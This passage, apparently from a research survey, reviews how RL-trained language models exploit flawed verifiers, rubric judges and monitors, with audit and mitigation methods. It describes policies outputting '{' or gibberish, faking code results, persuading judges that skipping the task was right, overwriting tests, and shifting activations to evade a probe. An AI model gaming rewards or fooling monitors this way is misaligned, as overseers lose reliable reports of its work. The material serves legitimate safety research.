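Egashira and colleagues deliberately added errors to a perfect checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters using a variant of GRPO. At each step, they computed the true reward and both error rates from all 256 outputs.

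Random errors mostly delayed learning, as did a rule that rejected correct answers containing a certain piece of mathematical formatting. The policy stopped using that formatting, which made the verifier more accurate as training went on, and then learned normally. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that learned to answer in Chinese when the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English.

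Systematic false positives did lasting harm. One rule accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, after which the rule rewarded almost every output and learning stalled. The policy was still better than at the start, because aiming close to the right answer does not conflict with getting it right.

Other rules accepted any output that contained a given word. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker. The results differed because training reinforced the behavior that tends to accompany each word, along with the word itself. Policies trained with the "Certainly" rule opened with that word and then mostly reasoned correctly. Those trained with the "python" rule wrote Python-like code, which was never run, and then made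 up a result.

According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the loss in accuracy followed the product of two quantities measured at the start: how often the base policy produces the trigger, and the trigger's conditional advantage, which is roughly how much better outputs with the trigger score than others in their group. A trigger that caused a wrong acceptance only half the time was not exploited, because its conditional advantage was too low. Suppose outputs with the trigger are always wrong and the checker accepts half of them, so they earn 0.5 on average. If the other outputs in the group average 0.6, training makes the trigger rarer.

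The error rate alone would not have predicted these outcomes. In one comparison, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer caused a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides caused only a plateau, even though its error rate was strictly higher. A plausible reason is that under a one-sided rule, a model is most likely to have its answer accepted if it aims somewhere other than the right answer.

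### Loopholes that policies found in real checkers

Planted errors are convenient to study but may be easier to find than natural ones. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Helff and colleagues with a logic checker that had no planted errors. The policy had to find a rule that assigned the right label to each of a set of examples, but the checker tested only the labels. Policies learned to list the labels one by one without finding a rule. The reward gap opened at about step 250 and reached 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500, while the true reward stalled. The checker was a deterministic program, which shows that a verifier can apply its test exactly and still be unsafe if it tests the wrong thing.

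In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared several answer checkers while training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. A rule-based checker graded each answer first, and in most runs a small language model then rechecked every answer the rules had rejected. At each saved checkpoint, GPT-4o compared 1,000 new answers with the answer key. GPT-4o's judgments can be wrong, but they agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 200 answers.

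One of the small models was an unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. The researchers also fine-tuned a copy to verify answers. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) from 0.68 to 0.73 and recall (the share of correct answers accepted) from 0.49 to 0.62. But when the fine-tuned verifier was used to train the policy, its reward jumped above GPT-4o's estimate at around step 450, and the policy's accuracy then collapsed. The policy had started to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. The rewards from the rules alone and from the original model stayed close to GPT-4o's estimate.

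The failure came late in the hacked run, and the run's best checkpoint still averaged 58.1% on six benchmarks, compared with 58.3% with the original model and 55.1% with rules alone. But a developer who chose a checkpoint by its training reward would have kept one from after the failure.

Majority voting removes the answer key. The training program samples a group of answers, treats the most common one as correct and rewards every answer that matches it. This can work at first even when the majority is often wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which only 37% of majority answers were correct at the start but 92% of rewards were, because wrong answers seldom match a wrong majority. Say that none of 16 answers is correct, four agree on the same wrong result and the other 12 are all different. The four are wrongly rewarded, but the other 12 correctly get no reward. If training leads all 16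 to agree on the wrong result, every reward is wrong. In another run that Gupta and Joshi cite, on a large training set, the share of correct rewards fell from roughly 0.80 to 0.48 over about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. This is not drift in the strict sense, since the vote changes with the policy, but here too training on the reward makes it less accurate.

### Why accuracy before training was a poor guide

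Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier was better than the original on ordinary answers but still failed in training, because an ordinary test set contains no answers like "{". Testing verifiers on deliberately deceptive answers helps only partly, because it doesn't show which loopholes the policy will find. The researchers built 13 kinds of deceptive answer and counted how often each verifier accepted them. Fine-tuning increased the verifier's acceptance of meaningless symbols from 23.6% to 29.5%, which fits its later failure. But it lowered acceptance of gibberish from 20.8% to 10.6%, and gibberish was one of the two patterns the policy later exploited. The original verifier's run didn't go wrong, even though that verifier accepted gibberish about twice as often.

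Verifiers that gave a verdict without writing out reasoning did much better on these tests. One of them, with half a billion parameters, accepted at most 0.4% of the answers in any main category. Phrases such as "I verified this by checking step by step" misled several of the verifiers that reasoned in text.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a model on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the tests, and penalised outputs that a monitor flagged as cheating. Simulated monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate and made only random mistakes prevented cheating at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. Real monitors make systematic mistakes, which the model can learn to exploit.

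Selection error did better than ordinary accuracy because the test explanations included padded ones. Arunkumar and colleagues knew their task well enough to guess what a policy might do and test for it. Researchers without that knowledge might measure selection error only on ordinary outputs, where it could fail to reveal a loophole just as accuracy does.

### Runs in which the verifier stayed valid

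The longest run in which the share of wrongly accepted outputs did not grow lasted 800 steps and used leaky unit tests from MBPP, a set of short Python problems. MBPP's original tests accept 15.3% of the base policy's programs that a stricter set of tests rejects, though only about half of these programs were wrong when inspected. Gupta and Joshi report that the leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.20.

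This is good evidence that the policy did not learn to exploit the tests, but it doesn't show that the false positive rate, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, stayed constant. If wrong programs fall from 40% to 20% of all outputs while wrongly accepted programs stay at 4% of all outputs, the false positive rate doubles from 10% to 20%.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* tested a 27-billion-parameter judge that reads a solution without seeing the answer key and returns the probability that the final answer is correct. The researchers adjusted these probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then froze the judge and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on its scores. They used an answer key to label all 25,600 outputs, but these labels did not affect training.

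The judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout the 100 steps, and the judge ranked correct answers well above wrong ones. The policy's accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the answer key supplied the reward and 72.8% with random rewards. Answers grew longer by almost exactly the same amount with the judge as with the answer key, so the extra length probably did not come from the policy exploiting the judge.

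The judge was less reliable on difficult problems. In a 50-step run on problems the base policy usually failed, the judge's average score was 0.28, although only 17% of answers were correct. This overconfidence did not grow during the run, as the share of wrong answers it judged correct stayed at 9–10%. Both results come from single-seed runs, and in both the researchers were testing their own company's model.

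In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used a critic as the verifier. PPO trains a critic alongside the policy to predict, from a partly written answer, whether the finished answer will be correct. The researchers took a critic from an ordinary run with an answer key, froze it, and continued training the policy with a reward based only on the critic's score. After correcting for the critic's tendency to give longer answers lower scores, they gave answers above a threshold a reward of 1 and all others 0.

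Over 310 steps the critic remained equally good at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, but its threshold for accepting an answer became too lenient. At first it accepted 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points more answers than were correct, and by step 300 the difference was 4.5 to 5.4 points. The policy's true accuracy on the training problems rose by only one or two points in that time, so most of the apparent improvement was false. At step 300 the policy averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for a policy trained with the answer key and 40.0% at the start.

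This was also a mild test of the critic, which had been trained on more than half a million labelled answers from the same line of models, including some from slightly later in training than the policy it judged. Even training on the answer key changed the policy only a little, so the critic did not have to score very different outputs.

### Run length, type of error or a weak policy

Run length explains some of the contrast. The calibrated judge's 100 steps would have been too few to reveal the failures that began at steps 250 and 450. But Egashira and colleagues' near-miss rule failed by step 50, after about 13,000 outputs, while the critic's ranking still worked after more than 300,000. The leaky tests also kept working for longer than any failed run described here. Steps are a poor unit for comparing studies, because a step with a higher learning rate or a larger batch can change the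 policy much more.

The type of error is the best-supported explanation, because several experiments changed only the verifier. Arunkumar and colleagues used the same starting policy and 150 steps throughout, and the results ranged from no harm to a loss of all progress. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, changing one word turned a plateau into a collapse. When Li and colleagues rewarded the critic's length-corrected score directly, without the threshold, accuracy at first rose higher than with the answer key, but it later declined in every such run as the policy exploited the remaining length bias. With the threshold, a higher score earned no extra reward once an answer had passed, and training was stable.

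This may also explain the leaky tests. Each weak test suite accepts certain wrong programs for one problem. Writing such a program doesn't help the policy on other problems, whereas padding or a magic word works on all of them. Gupta and Joshi therefore classify the leaky tests as errors the policy cannot exploit.

A weak policy can also make a verifier look safe. In the replication by Arunkumar and colleagues, the sufficiency verifier did almost no damage to Phi-3.5-mini when the model's true reward started at 0.672. After longer fine-tuning raised the starting value to 0.764, the same verifier caused a loss of 0.087. So a clean result with a small policy may not carry over to a better one. Size is not the only factor, since Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B resisted hacking that Qwen models of similar size learned. Easier problems also reduce cheating, because honest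 work earns more on them. In Wong and colleagues' programming task, with no monitor, all runs on the hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% on the easy ones.

Most of these studies include too few runs to show how much the outcome depends on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe ten runs against the same pass/fail judge on mathematics problems, differing only in their random seed. Five collapsed, mostly into empty answers, and that behavior took hold within about 170 steps. A single run would therefore have had an even chance of making the judge look safe. The calibrated judge's results come from one run each, and the critic's from at most three repeats of the same setup.

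A verifier can lose accuracy even when the policy does not learn to hack it. Wong and colleagues also used a probe on the policy's internal activations as a training penalty. Even where cheating did not take hold, the policy could learn to change those activations in ways that made the probe less likely to flag it. Someone who looked only at the policy's behavior would have concluded that the probe still worked.

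## Rubric and judge rewards checked by independent graders

Many tasks have neither an answer key nor a program that can compute the true reward. For example, a correct answer to a medical question can still be incomplete or far too long. Developers often have a cheap judge model score such answers against a rubric during training. To check whether the judge stays valid, researchers use stronger models, preferably from other developers, as reference graders that periodically regrade a sample of the current policy's outputs.

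Each criterion in the rubric has a weight $w_k$. The judge sets $g_k=1$ if the answer meets the criterion and $g_k=0$ if it doesn't, and the reward is $\sum_k w_k g_k / \sum_k w_k$. If three criteria have weights 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and last earns 0.7. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model's preferences defined the true reward. Here the true reward is what a competent person would think of the answer, and the reference graders only estimate it.

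### A weak judge and a strong judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward in one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in another. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts. The panel used the same rubrics and instructions as the training judge, so any gap between their scores came from the judges themselves.

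On the base policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. It wrongly accepted 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of all science criteria. The false positive rate is higher because it is calculated only over the criteria that the panel rejected. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on about 92% of criteria in each subject.

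To see what training was teaching the policy, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at newly credited criteria, which the training judge accepted at one checkpoint but had rejected at the previous one. Let $N_{i,k}=1$ if criterion $k$ of prompt $i$ is newly credited and $J_{i,k}=1$ if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}\,J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}}.$$

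With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the weak judge's medical scores, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

A rising exploitation rate doesn't by itself prove that the judge's error rate rose, because the exploitation rate can also rise when the policy meets fewer new criteria. Suppose the judge wrongly credits 100 new criteria in every interval. If the policy meets 150 new criteria in an early interval and 50 in a late one, the exploitation rate rises from 40% to 67%.

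The rewards are better evidence. In the weak medical run, the training judge's score rose until the end or very close to it, but the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy's score with GPT-4.1 as the grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Training with the strong judge ended at 0.316. Training with the weak judge still improved the policy substantially overall, and only the later part made it worse.

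GPT-4o-mini's mistakes also changed more in number than in kind. A model sorted 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs by cause. In 36%, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something not stated in the answer, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a vague match with the topic. These shares barely changed during training and were similar for both judges, though the weak judge produced about seven times as many wrong credits. So the policy could earn wrong credits without a new loophole like the "{" in Huang and colleagues' experiment. An audit of early outputs could have identified all three kinds of mistake, but it couldn't have predicted how common they would become.

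### How reliable the panel is

Mahmoud and colleagues checked their graders against medical and science experts, who had labeled about 3,200 answer-criterion pairs in each subject as "met" or "not met". The table gives macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the two results. A perfect grader scores 100.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
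| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| The panel's unanimous rejections | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel members and GPT-OSS-120B each agreed with the experts about as well as human experts agree with one another on similar tasks. So in the runs where GPT-OSS-120B supplied the reward, the panel was about as reliable as the grader it was checking, and it may have rejected some credits that were deserved.

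Mahmoud and colleagues describe the exploitation rate as a lower bound because a credit counts as exploitation only if every panel member rejects it. But the rate is a lower bound only if unanimous rejections are nearly always right, and the panel's unanimous verdicts matched the experts' labels no better than its best member's verdicts did. The experts labeled answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo rather than from the trained policies, so their labels wouldn't show whether the panel's accuracy changed during training.

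### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

A policy can also exploit a rubric that the judge applies correctly. To separate this from judge error, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel's models compare the base policy's answers with the final checkpoint's, with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel's models preferred the final checkpoint's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the base policy's on 78.4% when they didn't.

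The graders without the rubric also rated five qualities and the answer as a whole on a seven-point scale. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. Answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. A likely cause is that 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should include is easier than listing every way it could mislead. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, since no run used a rebalanced rubric.

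The 78.4% figure depends partly on the graders' instructions, which were to count false claims and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Graders with different instructions might have minded the length less. The result also varied with the prompts. On HealthBench, a majority of graders preferred the base policy on 57% of the prompts with a clear winner, and overall quality fell by only 0.24 points.

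A stronger judge reduced the decline in quality but did not prevent it. In the medical runs, overall quality as rated by GPT-5.4 fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge. This measure, the self-internalization gap, compares how the policy answers with and without the rubric.

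1. For each of 300 prompts $x$, the researchers put the rubric $C$ in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers.
2. The policy computes how probable each answer is with the rubric in view, as an average log-probability per token, $\ell(y\mid x,C)$.
3. It does the same without the rubric, giving $\ell(y\mid x)$.
4. The gap is the average of $\ell(y\mid x)-\ell(y\mid x,C)$ over all the answers.

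If an answer's tokens have an average log-probability of −0.8 with the rubric and −1.1 without it, the answer contributes −0.3 to the gap. The gap is normally negative, and its size estimates the KL divergence per token between answering with the rubric and answering without it. It approaches zero as the policy learns to answer without the rubric the way it would with it.

In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97. Any two curves that rise quickly and then level off will correlate, so the gap's timing is more informative. With the weak judge, the gap came closest to zero in the middle of training and then stalled or reversed. Its best checkpoint was within 100 steps of the panel's in every run, while the training judge's score was highest at the end of the run. The choice of checkpoint made little difference, however. In the weak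 medical runs at three policy sizes, choosing by the training judge's score would have lowered the panel's score by 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points, compared with at most 0.1 when choosing by the gap.

The measure would mislead if answers written with the rubric got worse during training, because the gap could then close without any improvement. The panel graded those answers in the weak-judge runs and found no decline. Even the base policy scored 0.75 on medical prompts when it could see the rubric, about twice the score that training reached without it.

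But the gap can't be used to detect a bad rubric, because it measures progress toward answers written to satisfy that rubric. In the strong medical run, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, even though graders without the rubric preferred the base policy. Each of these results comes from a single training seed.

### Two judges every 20 steps

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, graded the policy more often and on prompts from other datasets. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers to test questions from HealthBench-Hard or from ResearchQA, a set of research questions. Claude Sonnet costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so it is affordable for periodic checks but not for scoring every training output.

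The researchers tracked the reward gap and the overclaim fraction, which is the share of all criteria that the training judge accepts and the reference judge rejects. The training judge's harsh verdicts can offset its generous ones in the reward gap, but the overclaim fraction counts only the generous ones. The two measures were usually close because the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, hardly ever rejected a criterion that the reference judge, Claude, accepted.

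For the 8-billion-parameter policy on medical prompts, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. The reward gap widened from 29 to 44 points. Over steps 400 to 600, Claude's score averaged 28.2% and the overclaim fraction averaged 40.4%, so GPT-4o-mini accepted roughly 56% of the criteria that Claude rejected. On science prompts, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. By then, the policy's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

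Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in either judge would shift its curve without making the two curves diverge. They concede that a reference judge whose errors changed with the policy could also make them diverge. That explanation is unlikely here because the answers are full of placeholders.

These runs support Mahmoud and colleagues' findings less strongly than an unrelated study would, because both teams worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and both used GPT-4o-mini as the judge with rubrics from the same collection. The two teams have shown convincingly that this judge fails on these rubrics, but other weak judges may fail differently or not at all.

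### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same trick at every step. For example, a tidy summary at the top of every answer may always earn credit for "well-organized". Rubric dropout randomly removes a share $f$ of each rubric's criteria from the reward, with a new selection at every step. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. Unlike rewriting rubrics during training, this method leaves the judge and the full rubric unchanged.

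Dropout doesn't make a trick unprofitable on average. Let $\delta_k$ be the difference between an answer's verdict on criterion $k$ and its group's average. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the answer's advantage is proportional to $\sum_k w_k\delta_k$. If each criterion is dropped independently, the mean and variance of this sum are

$$(1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2.$$

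Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. With $f=0.5$, both have a mean lead of 2, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. The reward for excelling on one criterion is therefore noisier, which may slow the policy in learning tricks that exploit a single criterion. Yang and colleagues treat this as an intuition rather than a proven mechanism.

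The table shows Claude's average score over steps 400 to 600, with the overclaim fraction in brackets, both in percent.

| Policy and subject | Full rubric | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 (40.4) | 29.2 (38.9) | 30.1 (37.2) |
| 8B, science | 50.4 (37.3) | 56.8 (29.8) | 57.4 (29.5) |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 (47.1) | 23.9 (45.9) | 26.2 (41.2) |
| 4B, science | 41.6 (46.7) | 47.0 (40.3) | 43.7 (43.4) |
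| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 (57.6) | 18.0 (53.2) | 16.3 (55.3) |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 (48.3) | 36.8 (45.4) | 37.8 (44.1) |

The overclaim fraction fell in every comparison. The reward gap also fell, except with the smallest policy in medicine, where it rose slightly. With one run per condition, medical gains of a point or two could be due to chance, but the science gains are larger and more consistent. Dropping 60% of the criteria slightly hurt results in medicine, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

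Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria cover the same thing, dropping each with a 50% probability removes both only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and kept or dropped each group as a whole, which improved the results further.

Dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. At 8 billion parameters, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping training without dropout at its peak would have given 67.5%, above the 57.4% that dropout averaged late in the run. A developer who can run periodic reference grading would therefore gain more from stopping early than from dropout, but dropout adds almost no overhead and the two can be combined.

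### Judges with planted biases

When two judges disagree, it is often unclear which is wrong and why. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known bias to the reward. One judge scored each answer normally. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever it found a chosen feature: specific words, a specific format, phrases that wish the reader well, or praise of the answer itself. The total reward minus the normal score is exactly how much a policy gained from the added bias, but it doesn't reveal any natural errors in the normal score.

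They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each bias on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions, for a total of eight runs. They counted exploitation as starting at the first step where both the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature passed a threshold. Because the thresholds are arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations of them and took the most common result.

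Exploitation began in six runs, between steps 68 and 478. A developer who stopped checking at step 250 would have missed three of them. The policy never exploited the well-wishing bias in instruction following or the format bias in medicine. Wang and colleagues suspect it produced those features too rarely to discover the bonus, and longer training might have changed that.

The table lists the six runs in order of onset, with the full range across thresholds in brackets. The odds ratio, taken from the first 60 steps, is the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A value below 1 means the feature is less common in successful answers.

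| Task and planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset, in steps | Agent's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, well-wishing | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 | +7 |
| Medicine, specific words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 | −5 |
| Instructions, specific words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 | +16 |
| Instructions, format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 | +82 |
| Medicine, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 | −6 |
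| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 | +4 |

Features associated with good answers tended to become established sooner. A plausible reason is that training on genuine quality makes these features more common, so the policy receives the bonus more often. The pattern isn't perfect, and six runs are too few to separate this effect from that of how often the base policy wrote each feature, which Egashira and colleagues found to matter.

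Exploitation also spread at different speeds. In five runs, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps of onset. Exploitation of the format bias spread much more slowly, apparently because the format was hard to produce. When asked directly for each feature, the base policy produced the format 66% of the time and the other features at least 95% of the time.

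The agent in the table is a language model with tools for reading and analysing training logs. It could see the rubrics, prompts, answers and total scores, but not the normal score or the bonus. It compared early and late answers, formed a hypothesis about what had changed, tested it with its own code and searched for the step where the change began. It flagged all six runs. Its estimates of the starting step were off by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them in the run where exploitation spread slowly. A simpler monitor, which examined sampled steps one at a time, missed three runs.

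The comparison doesn't show how well the agent would work as an alarm during training, because the agent dated exploitation after the fact, from finished logs. All six runs contained exploitation, so the comparison also doesn't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a healthy run. General-purpose coding agents also flagged all six runs, but with larger total errors of 198 to 420 steps.

### When the reference grader is fooled too

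If the policy learns to fool the reference judge as well as the training judge, both scores rise and training appears to be working. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reported this failure in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge and fine-tuned smaller judges on its scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score directly, while others wrote out their reasoning first. After fine-tuning, both kinds agreed with the reference judge about equally well on a fixed test set.

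When the policy was trained against judges that didn't reason, its training reward rose while the reference judge's score fell, which is the familiar pattern of overoptimisation. The policy trained against reasoning judges earned very high scores from the reference judge as well. When the researchers read its answers, they found that it had learned to avoid the task and persuade the judge that this was right, even though the reference judge's instructions already contained a rule against manipulative answers.

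The same strategy worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares answers with a baseline model's, an 8-billion-parameter policy won 89.6% of comparisons and ranked above several far more capable models, according to Gupta and Joshi. The smaller judges had learned from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, so they probably shared its weaknesses. OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, so the GPT-4.1 result doesn't show that the strategy would work on graders from other developers.

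GPT-OSS-120B was also the strong training judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, where its score stayed close to the panel's. Agreement with the panel is better evidence than agreement with GPT-OSS-120B alone, because two of the three panel members came from other developers. But the scores would also stay close if the judge and the panel made the same mistake.

Judges from different developers do share many mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority answer of 100 people as the truth. The average correlation $\bar\phi$ between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

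$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.18.$$

With the same correlation, a panel of three is equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of questions and the best single judge on 71.8%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

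These questions were short and often ambiguous, so the exact figures may not apply to long medical answers. But the same pattern appears when judges compare pairs of chatbot responses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers on RewardBench, which tests how well judges pick the better response. The correlation between Gemini judges was 0.40, so choosing different providers did little to make the errors independent. Combining frontier judges with weaker open models reduced the overlap in errors but didn't always make the majority vote more accurate.

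Shared errors matter more in training than these averages suggest, because training shifts the policy toward outputs that the training judge gets wrong. Suppose the training judge and the reference grader each wrongly accept 10% of bad answers. If their errors were independent, the reference grader would wrongly accept 10% of the bad answers that fooled the training judge. If their errors had a correlation of 0.4, it would accept 46% of them. The reward gap would miss nearly half of the training judge's wrong acceptances, even before training made some of them more common.

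People can catch a mistake that all the models share, as Liu and colleagues did by reading the answers. But few studies in this area had people check the trained policies' answers. Yang and colleagues collected no human data, and the experts in Mahmoud and colleagues' study graded answers from models other than the trained policies. These two studies are therefore strong evidence that the weak judge stopped agreeing with better judges, but weaker evidence that the strong judge stayed valid.

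## How to measure a verifier at each checkpoint, and how the measurement misleads

Most developers can't compute the true reward for every output, so they have to audit a verifier using a limited number of labels from experts or strong graders. They need enough labels to detect a change, and the labels must measure exactly what the verifier is supposed to check. Otherwise, an audit can miss real drift or make an error-free verifier look faulty.

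### An audit in six steps

Suppose a verifier accepts or rejects answers to a fixed set of prompts, and the developer wants to know its error rates at one checkpoint.

1. Sample answers from the checkpoint with the same instructions, temperature and length limit as in training, because other settings can produce a different mix of mistakes.
2. Run the verifier on all the answers and separate the accepted ones from the rejected ones.
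3. Draw answers at random from each group and obtain a trusted label for each, from people or a reference grader that can't see the verdict.
4. Weight the labels by the size of each group, compute both error rates and attach an interval to each.
5. Repeat the procedure for the base policy on the same prompts. The graders should see both policies' answers in one shuffled batch, so that a change in their standards doesn't look like a change in the verifier.
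6. Run the verifier on a stored set of wrong answers from earlier checkpoints and report the result separately.

The weights in step 4 matter because the two groups usually differ in size. Let $a$ be the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, $e$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and $w$ the share of rejected answers that are wrong. Then

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{a\,e}{a\,e+(1-a)\,w},\qquad \mathrm{FNR}=\frac{(1-a)(1-w)}{(1-a)(1-w)+a(1-e)}.$$

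Suppose the verifier accepts 80% of answers. The developer labels 200 accepted answers and finds 4 wrong, then labels 200 rejected answers and finds 184 wrong. Without weights, the false positive rate would be 4 out of 188, or 2%, and the false negative rate would be 16 out of 212, or 7.5%. The formula gives 8% and 2%, because each label from the accepted group represents four times as many answers as each label from the rejected group.

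A developer can also check false negatives continuously during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that sends about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small verifier model and uses its verdicts to estimate the false negative rate. The small model's errors can distort this estimate, so developers still need trusted labels alongside it.

The stored answers in step 6 are useful only after a verifier refresh. They are needed to check whether it still catches mistakes that the current policy no longer makes, because a fresh sample contains few or none of them.

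### What to report

In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi recommend that studies report the verifier's false positive and false negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, or Youden's index with an interval. They also ask for an estimate of the true reward beside the training reward, results from the best and final checkpoints, the variation between seeds, the verifier's version and settings, and, separately, the grader that produced the final evaluation. If the verifier is a model, they say researchers should try to fool it and report how often they succeed.

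Reporting both error rates is better than reporting Youden's index alone. If the false positive rate rises from 3% to 15% while the false negative rate falls from 17% to 5%, the index stays at 0.80, even though the policy may have begun to exploit the verifier.

Wan and colleagues propose a simpler test in *No Free Checker*, their survey of verifiers for robots. At each checkpoint, the developer gives the outputs that the training verifier accepted to a panel of verifiers kept out of training, and reports the share that the panel rejects. They have not run the test, but nothing in it is specific to robots.

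This share estimates the hacked share, which indicates how much of the current reward is undeserved. As with the leaky unit tests, wrong acceptances can stay just as common while the false positive rate rises, because the policy gives fewer wrong answers in total. To learn whether the verifier has become worse at catching mistakes, the developer also needs labels for rejected outputs.

The panel's own mistakes also matter more when wrong acceptances are rare. If 2% of accepted answers are wrong, and the panel catches 90% of these but wrongly rejects 3% of the good ones, it will reject 4.7% of all accepted answers. About 60% of those rejections will be mistakes. A developer can estimate this share by having people recheck a sample of the rejections. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting how often two human annotators agree, because studies often treat human labels as correct without measuring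 their error rate.

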